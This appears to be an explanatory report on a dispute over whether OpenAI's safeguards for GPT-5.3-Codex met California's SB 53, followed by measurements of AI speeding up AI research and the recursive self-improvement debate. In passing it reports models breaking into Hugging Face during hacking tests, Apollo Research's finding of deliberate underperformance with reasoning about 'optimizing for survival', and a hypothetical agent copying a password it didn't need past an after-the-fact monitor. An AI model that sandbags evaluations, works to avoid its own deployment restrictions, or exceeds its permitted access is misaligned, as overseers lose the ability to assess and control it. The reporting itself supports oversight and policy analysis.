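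- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from using its own models internally, and comply with it
- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, for which a system card is enough
- make no materially false or misleading statement about its compliance

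A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The law lets a company choose its own safeguards. It does not, for example, require two engineers to approve every change to a monitoring system. But if the company promises this in its framework and then lets one engineer make a change alone, it has broken the law, even if nothing goes wrong.

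California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.15 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but provides no method for counting violations. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so the Midas Project could not take OpenAI to court under SB 53 itself.

For any company large enough to face this penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also added an exception for statements a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The exception covers only statements. If OpenAI honestly misread its framework, its claim to have complied might be lawful, but its failure to comply could still be a violation.

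### The disputed passage

In OpenAI's framework, the row for High cybersecurity capability lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The risk column describes an increase in cyberattacks and, separately, the danger that a model could get past the sandboxes and monitors OpenAI uses to constrain it. The description of this second danger begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

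The safeguards column requires High-standard protection "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". It does not mention autonomy.

A model with long-range autonomy could carry out an operation such as a cyberattack without human direction. The framework's definition of long-range autonomy includes deceiving people when that is part of the plan. The two sides disagree about whether long-range autonomy, a condition in the risk column, also limits the requirement in the safeguards column.

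| Reading | Model has long-range autonomy | Model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project: any High model | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| OpenAI: only with long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

OpenAI's defence therefore needs its reading of the text to be right and the model to have lacked long-range autonomy.

### The complaint and the reply

The Midas Project argued that the High rating had triggered a requirement for safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. It also said OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The group said OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because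 SB 53 requires so little: a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, but must not break it or lie about it.

OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card published with the model, writing that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had always meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, and would make this explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. The model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, the spokesperson said, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this judgment.

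OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its internal monitoring was not adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which the framework requires it to show that its safeguards are sufficient. It had been monitoring its internal use of Codex since about September 2025, but the monitor was asynchronous, meaning it reviewed the agent's actions afterward. For example, if an agent repairing training code copied a password it didn't need, an asynchronous monitor might report this an hour later, when the agent had already used the password. A monitor that checked each command before it ran could block the copying.

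OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that its internal use was too small to count as "large-scale", a term the framework does not define. It had already said that nearly all its engineers used Codex every week, and it was now advertising that the new model had helped develop itself.

OpenAI could also have argued that it had only treated the model as High, without definite evidence that the model met that threshold. But the system card says treating the model as High activated "the associated safeguards", which suggests the precautionary rating was enough to trigger them.

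### Which reading fits the text

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, rejected OpenAI's explanation. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he wrote after reading the documents. He thought OpenAI was calling the text ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors, so Calvin knows the law well but also has an interest in seeing it enforced. Mowshowitz also considered the wording clear.

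The table's structure supports them. Its safeguards column already sets conditions, requiring protection against misuse "for external deployment" and protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI could have added a condition about autonomy in the same line if it had wanted one.

The appendix named in the disputed line is stronger evidence for the Midas Project's reading. It lists five arguments OpenAI can use to show that its protection against a misaligned model is sufficient, and one is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. That argument makes sense if every High model needs a safeguards case, as the Midas Project reads the line, because for some models the case will be that they can't act alone. On OpenAI's reading, a model without long-range autonomy needs no case, so the argument would have little use for a High cyber model.

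There is also a reasonable argument for OpenAI's reading. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose safeguards by first working out how a risk could arise. The row describes only one danger from a model escaping control, and that danger depends on long-range autonomy. Without that autonomy, the safeguards would have no risk to address.

The ambiguity existed before OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from April 2025, said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. A footnote added that the safeguards might apply only with long-range autonomy, and that this was unclear. The same analysis called OpenAI "very untrustworthy" on safety, so it was unlikely to be making excuses for the company.

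The Midas Project's reading is still the more natural one, and the "probably" in the 2025 analysis supports it. OpenAI had also written the text and found the problem before the release, so it could have published a corrected framework on launch day. If the correction was a material change, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publicly justify narrowing a protection just as its first High cyber model came out. OpenAI avoided that by presenting the new wording as what it had always meant.

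### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Even on OpenAI's own reading, an important safeguard depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, an ability that the company did not yet know how to test. The system card says that OpenAI had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for it and had to rely on proxies, meaning tests of something related.

The only proxy OpenAI named was Terminal-Bench, on which GPT-5.3-Codex had scored well above its predecessor. That score could be evidence that the model lacked autonomy only if OpenAI had decided beforehand that an autonomous model would score higher still, and it published no such threshold. The score isn't good evidence of long-range autonomy either, because Terminal-Bench tasks give the agent a clear goal and a command line, with no defenders to avoid and nobody to deceive.

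According to the framework's appendix, a model's failure to act alone in evaluations of long-range autonomy would show that it lacks autonomous capability. OpenAI did not have robust evaluations of this kind. Its experts' judgment may have been sound, but outsiders had no way to check it.

OpenAI's own statements made the judgment harder to accept. The launch announcement promoted the model for work lasting days, and in November OpenAI had already advertised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for very long tasks. In the cybersecurity section of the February system card, the company said GPT-5.3-Codex's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

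These descriptions don't settle the matter, because an agent can work for a long time without meeting the framework's definition. An agent can spend two days on a racing game while automatic messages prompt it to keep improving the game, and most of its mistakes will only slow it down. But an agent attacking a company has to choose its own next step, and a single mistake may expose it.

The best published evidence for OpenAI's conclusion came from Irregular, the outside testing company, which found that the model failed its multi-stage attack scenarios every time. METR's results, published ten days after Nolan's article, also showed no gain over GPT-5.2 in the length of task the model could complete. But they don't rule out long-range autonomy, because on METR's curve GPT-5.3-Codex would complete about 30% of tasks that take an expert 24 hours. That is too unreliable for most employers, but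 when a company runs many agents at once, one that tried to cause harm could do so even if such attempts rarely succeeded.

Apollo Research's findings on deliberate underperformance were another reason for caution. Apollo documented cases in which the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. When a model underperforms on purpose, the framework suggests either trying to bring out its full ability or assuming a conservative upper limit on that ability. OpenAI did not say whether it had done either when assessing the model's autonomy.

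Mowshowitz argued that if OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, it should have treated the model as having it. OpenAI had followed this principle when it rated the model High in cybersecurity, but for autonomy it instead took a lack of evidence as a reason to leave the safeguards out. The model probably did fall short of the framework's definition, given how badly it did in Irregular's scenarios, but OpenAI had not shown this by the standard it applied to cybersecurity in the same document.

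### Whether the law punishes stronger promises

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had violated its framework, but he also saw a weakness in SB 53, which would punish the company for making a good commitment and then being honest about not meeting it. A rival that had promised nothing specific about internal use could have released the same model with the same monitoring without breaking a promise.

Suppose one company promises that a monitor will check every action its agents take, and another promises to "apply appropriate oversight". If both check only half of the actions, the first has clearly violated its framework, but the second has a good chance of arguing that half was appropriate. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague when they next revise their frameworks.

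SB 53 limits this incentive in two ways. A company's framework has to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, and a company that weakens its commitments has to publish its reasons. Neither rule prevents vague wording. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The report found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels. Mowshowitz's argument predicts this behaviour, but competition between the companies could explain it just as well.

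He also thought the fines were too small to matter and said he wouldn't delay a release by even a day to avoid them. In his view, the law's main benefit was that "OpenAI appears to have broken the law" is much easier to explain to the public than a breach of a voluntary policy.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. The risk column of the disputed row had described this kind of danger, where a capable model gets past OpenAI's technical constraints.

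Critics immediately recalled the February dispute. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Johnston as saying that OpenAI had escaped the requirement by claiming that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. He said the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked "so where are the safeguards now".

The defence OpenAI used in February doesn't work for this incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High in cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated alone for days, so the safeguards seem to apply on either reading. The incident doesn't prove that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was an older and weaker model.

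The breach started a second argument about the framework's wording. Calvin and Johnston thought the models had probably reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston conceded that the text left room for doubt, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones in this attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

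By then, OpenAI had also found gaps in its testing. On July 20, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model had failed in new ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new evaluations and a monitor that covers the agent's whole course of action. This was some of the work on long-range autonomy that had been missing in February.

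SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, according to KQED. The law requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but most of the categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but KQED says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. AGORA's text of the law excludes only tests designed to bring out this deception, whereas OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. Even so, OpenAI would have had to file a report only if the models had deceived it in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and whether they did is debatable.

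### What had changed by December 2026

OpenAI's monitoring has become much stricter since the complaint. In February, its monitor could only report what an agent had already done. In August, OpenAI said it was monitoring all agentic use of Astra, including during training and evaluation, and that an alert triggers a security response to interrupt dangerous activity. On August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, OpenAI restarted a large Astra training run that it had paused.

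OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI wanted it to require companies to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing their models, and to improve their cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said such rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't easily afford to comply, but that the rules might still be necessary.

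OpenAI promised in February to clarify the framework's wording, but according to Axios, it was rewriting the framework in August because models were nearing the Critical thresholds. Requiring internal safeguards only for models capable of long-range autonomy would exempt fewer of OpenAI's models now than in February, because newer ones can work alone for much longer.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December, no lawsuit against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public, so no court had decided which reading of the framework is right.

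Alabama's attorney general did act over the July breach, announcing a subpoena on August 24 concerning OpenAI's oversight and safeguards (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama can't enforce SB 53, so its investigation has to rely on other laws.

California can also influence OpenAI through the terms of the company's restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for letting OpenAI restructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks the agreements. One requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, when making decisions about safety and security. This requirement applies regardless of what the Preparedness Framework says about long-range autonomy.

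## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI development

OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had accelerated its own development but gave no figure. The figures others published in 2026 range from a few percent to a factor of 52. They differ so much mainly because they measure different things: how fast a person finishes a task, how much code a company writes, how much more work staff think they get done, or how quickly each new model improves on the previous one. Only the last measures the speed of AI development itself.

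### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, is the most detailed account an AI company has given of its own work. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had cited figures of 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

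The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years and began to climb when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. Anthropic said the eightfold rise "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

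In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic believed the true gain was somewhat smaller. In the post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research asks Anthropic, among other things, exactly what question staff were given and how long they spent answering it.

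Anthropic also ran three experiments that come closer to research. In the first, each new model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warned that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't imply that a real training run would go 52 times faster.

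The second was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. That is around ten times the hours two people work in a week, but the agents could work in parallel. The agents designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

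For the third experiment, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which acted as judge and could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model like this is useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but it would be a poor replacement for the researcher because it would often turn a good decision into a worse one.

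### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 40 days' worth of the work five times faster. Those 40 days become 8, the other 60 stay as they are, and the project takes 68 days:

speedup = 100 ÷ (60 + 40 ÷ 5) = 100 ÷ 68 ≈ 1.47

If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 60 days, a speedup of 1.67 times. Further improvements to AI's speed would also save less time than the first, because its part now takes only 8 of the 68 days. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, with human code review becoming a bottleneck as staff produced more code.

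The example assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of code. If that were true at Anthropic, code output could not have risen eightfold. Even if coding took no time, someone who used to spend half their time on it could finish only twice as many projects, and so write only twice as much code. Staff must be writing a lot of code that they would once have skipped, or using more code to do the same things.

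Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, tried to work out what the extra code is worth. His simplest model, a standard one in economics, is

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With β at one half and no speedup in other work, eight times the code gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the output per researcher. Kwa found that this figure barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes.

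Kwa's estimate depends on what the code contains. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded by an amount in the middle of that range, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to roughly 2. Some of the code may also do little for research. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic lists it among the work that wouldn't have happened without Claude. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save four years of work the company had planned to do.

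Kwa's central estimate is that AI multiplies each researcher's output by about 2.5. The company's overall progress rises by less, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress grows with researchers' output to the power of 0.55, which gives 2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.7. Each step rests on rough guesses, but together they show how a company can write eight times as much code and make less than twice as much progress.

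The same method gives a rough estimate for the last quarter of 2025, when OpenAI was probably building GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic's code output per person was then 2.5 times its old level, which implies a gain of 1.6x per researcher and about 1.3x overall, before allowing for padding. OpenAI's gain may have been larger or smaller, but a speedup of up to 30% is a more realistic guess for that period than any of the mid-2026 figures.

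### The parts that resist speeding up

Waiting for compute is the clearest case of a delay that faster coding doesn't remove. An agent can write the code for ten experiments in an afternoon, but those experiments still have to compete with everyone else's for chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. It adds that the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so the record can't be credited entirely to Codex.

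Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue, so choosing which ones to test has become more important. When OpenAI sorted the text its agents produce for researchers by type of work, high-level planning was still a minimal share.

Results also need checking. Anthropic estimates that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website, leaving the rest to people or other tests. Safety checks can also delay development. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release while it improved its security and monitoring. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress.

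None of these limits is completely fixed. An agent that makes an experiment's code twice as efficient frees chips for another experiment, and an agent can finish an analysis while a researcher waits for the next training run. The 100-day example leaves out such gains.

### METR's trials and survey

METR has tried to measure the effect on individual programmers directly. In its first trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

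That result is out of date for current tools, since the trial ran from February to June 2025, when coding agents were new and far weaker. It is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, including those in Anthropic's poll.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one never finished a task on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Because the missing tasks and people were the ones likely to benefit most from AI, METR considers the measured speedup unreliable and probably too low.

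An outside analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so losing more of those tasks would lower the average.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and distinguished gains in speed from gains in value. For example, a researcher who used AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week by hand would be working much faster, but would gain little value if the dashboard hardly mattered to the project.

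| METR study | Participants | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 developers | 19% more time (95% range: 2% to 39% more) |
| Second trial, from August 2025 | 10 returning developers | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Second trial, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Median estimates of 3 times the speed and 1.4 to 2 times the value |

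An 18% cut in time is a speedup of 1.22, so even the better trial result is well below what people reported in the survey. Some of the difference must be real, since the survey came later and covered newer tools. But the response rate to METR's emails was only about 2%, and those who replied may have been unusually keen on AI. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

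### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the best measurement so far of the pace of AI development at a whole company. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment, only free use of Claude for the work.

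METR measured Anthropic's progress with an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale, and included models Anthropic hadn't released. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The index also mainly covers tasks with clear answers. AP (2026) did not mention that limitation when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A company could double its progress on well-defined coding problems without doubling it on the vaguer work that takes up much of a researcher's time.

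More staff or more chips could also explain a faster pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level by itself. This matches the figure from Kwa's method, though Kwa was writing about a period several months earlier.

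Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Anthropic's public statement in August had been more cautious than METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while writing in a private version of the same report that it was plausible the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

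The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a large acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thought the acceleration had been obvious for months.

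### What OpenAI has reported since February

OpenAI's September report contains far more numbers than the February announcement. It charts how much AI the company's median researcher used each day, valued at the prices customers pay. According to Willison (2026), this figure stayed near zero through February, the month of the announcement, then rose to about $50 in April, $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August.

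When OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped create itself, the typical member of its research organisation was using agents very little by later standards. This is consistent with the announcement, because a few heavy users can debug a training run, and Sottiaux had said that the people building Codex and the models were its heaviest users. A line near zero on a chart that goes up to $700 can also represent a fair amount of work, since the input for a 50-step task cost about 60 cents with good caching. But the low typical use suggests that the examples OpenAI gave in February came from a small part of the company.

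Use has since become much heavier. In mid-August, the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day. OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation, whereas before June the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. An hour of agent work isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, and OpenAI didn't try to convert between them.

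Some of the less direct evidence is more informative. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined, and as far as OpenAI knew, the questions had not moved to another channel run by people. Researchers had no reason to ask for less help just to improve a statistic, so these declines are good evidence that agents now solve many routine problems.

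OpenAI also said it had met its autumn 2025 goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said its measurements supported this, but did not state what score would have counted as failure. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That period includes models older than Astra. Even so, a system that needs help with most tasks of this length is a modest milestone, and OpenAI's definition allows for such help by including "under human direction".

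OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision. Pachocki says building one is OpenAI's most urgent priority. He expects progress to continue at its current speed until AI systems largely drive their own development. He also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

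OpenAI still hasn't said how much faster its research is going overall. It expects the overall pace to rise by less than its figures for code and experiments because, as in the 100-day example, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time.

### Whether the gains will compound

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that these bottlenecks will prevent runaway progress. He accepts that models now help improve themselves, but says recursive self-improvement also requires that models keep building better models, that each round bring a bigger gain than the last, and that the process not lose efficiency. He expects friction to keep all three conditions from being met, so that progress is closer to linear than exponential.

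One source of friction is that agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. Building a leading model means improving many things at once without making others worse, and Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can keep three or four agents busy, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar ideas. Finally, people decide which projects get scarce computing power, and better models don't end the arguments over it.

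Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and former White House adviser, had forecast the opposite in February in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He expected the leading AI companies to automate much of their research and engineering, increasing each company's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, within a year or two.

OpenAI's figures suggest that Ball may be right about the number of agents. In about three months, agents went from working fewer hours than people to working three times as many. At that rate, an AI company with a few thousand staff would have tens of thousands of agents well within Ball's two years. But Lambert also expects huge numbers of agents. He doubts that the ten-thousandth adds much, and hours worked don't measure how much each agent adds.

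METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence, and it somewhat supports Ball's forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. But METR's index mostly measures well-defined tasks, which Lambert expects agents to do well. He also predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, so one year at double speed fits his view too. If Lambert is right, the pace should settle near its new level once companies have automated the easy parts, whereas Ball's forecast implies that the much larger workforce should push it to three or four times the old rate, which would show up in the same index by late 2027.

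## The Boom Loop argument about AI and economic growth

The Boom Loop is the argument that AI which helps build AI will set off self-reinforcing economic growth. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the AI half of the idea to 1965, when Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, described an "intelligence explosion". Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. The Boom Loop extends this to the whole economy, where better AI would raise output and the extra output would pay for still better AI.

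### How people made the argument after the release

Matt Shumer made the AI half of the argument in his viral essay, "Something Big Is Happening". According to the summary *AI's self-improvement loop means each generation builds the next one faster*, he quoted OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex was instrumental in creating itself, and concluded that each generation helps build a smarter one, which builds the next one faster. In a longer excerpt, *AI is improving itself*, he explains that AI companies worked on coding first because building AI takes a lot of code. A model that writes code well can help build its successor, which then writes better code. He also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says the feedback between current and future models is "gathering steam month by month".

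The economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026) based the argument on release dates. OpenAI had gone from one Codex model to a much more powerful one in under two months, when gaps of six months or a year had been common. At that rate there would be at least four major releases a year, and by the third release, the next might take only a month.

The release dates don't support this very well, because GPT-5.2-Codex came out even sooner after its predecessor than GPT-5.3-Codex did. After GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI released six more numbered versions by November, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2, about one every six or seven weeks. So the pace of releases hardly changed, though the later versions may have been larger improvements.

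A week after the launch, Dean Ball discussed OpenAI's claim in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026). It was the sequel to his forecast that automation would expand each AI company's workforce to hundreds of thousands. The policy writer James Pethokoukis summed up recursive self-improvement as "Better AI begets better AI" and stressed that it requires no single breakthrough.

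With the economic half added, the argument has four premises:

1. AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, so each generation is better and arrives sooner.
2. Better AI makes skilled work cheaper, because the same money buys more of it, or work of higher quality.
3. Companies throughout the economy use this cheaper work, and total output rises.
4. Investors and AI companies spend part of the extra output on chips, data centres and research, which improves AI further and leads back to premise 1.

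All four could be true without growth speeding up for long, because the effect fades if each trip around the loop adds less than the last. The argument depends on how strong the feedback is, which is often unclear when people use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Two METR researchers point out in a July note (METR, 2026) that some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development without people. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex is evidence only of the first kind, which is the weakest.

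### A model of AI improving AI

A simple mathematical model shows how strong the feedback in premise 1 must be. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. How fast research raises A depends on two numbers.

- λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the rate of progress. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower.
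- β (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same effort produces progress at a rate 2^β times lower.

Together they give the formula below, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

growth rate of A ∝ (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in step with A. Putting A in place of research effort gives

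growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, doubling A also doubles the number of AI researchers, which by itself would double the rate of progress. But ideas are now harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Progress is therefore 2 ÷ 1.74 ≈ 1.15 times as fast as before, and the next doubling takes less time. If β = 1.25, the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides the rate by 2.38, which more than offsets the doubling of researchers, and progress slows to 0.84 times its earlier rate.

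If the first doubling takes 12 months, later ones take this long:

| β (with λ = 1) | λ − β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | 14.3 months | 17 months | 57 months | 24.6 years |

If λ − β is positive, the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling is quicker than the one before. If it is negative, AI still improves itself forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

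In the top row, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 93 months in total. In the model, A therefore reaches infinity in under eight years, which economists call a singularity. Real software can't be infinitely efficient, so something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration before then.

The size of λ − β also affects how quickly growth accelerates. At 0.02, each doubling would take only 1.4% less time than the last. It would take 50 doublings for the doubling time to halve, so nobody would notice the acceleration for years.

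Small changes in the assumptions can also turn acceleration into a slowdown. Nathan Lambert argues that copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, which is a reason to expect λ to be below 1. If λ were 0.7, the same β of 0.8 would produce a slowdown instead of a singularity, with successive doublings taking 12, 12.9 and 13.8 months.

The 12-month starting point is only an illustration. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms triple the efficiency of models each year, which is a doubling every 7.6 months.

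METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether the sign is positive, because better tools can raise the rate once without making it keep rising. A rate that kept rising because of AI itself, without growing budgets or more staff, would be evidence of a positive sign.

### What fixed computing power leaves out

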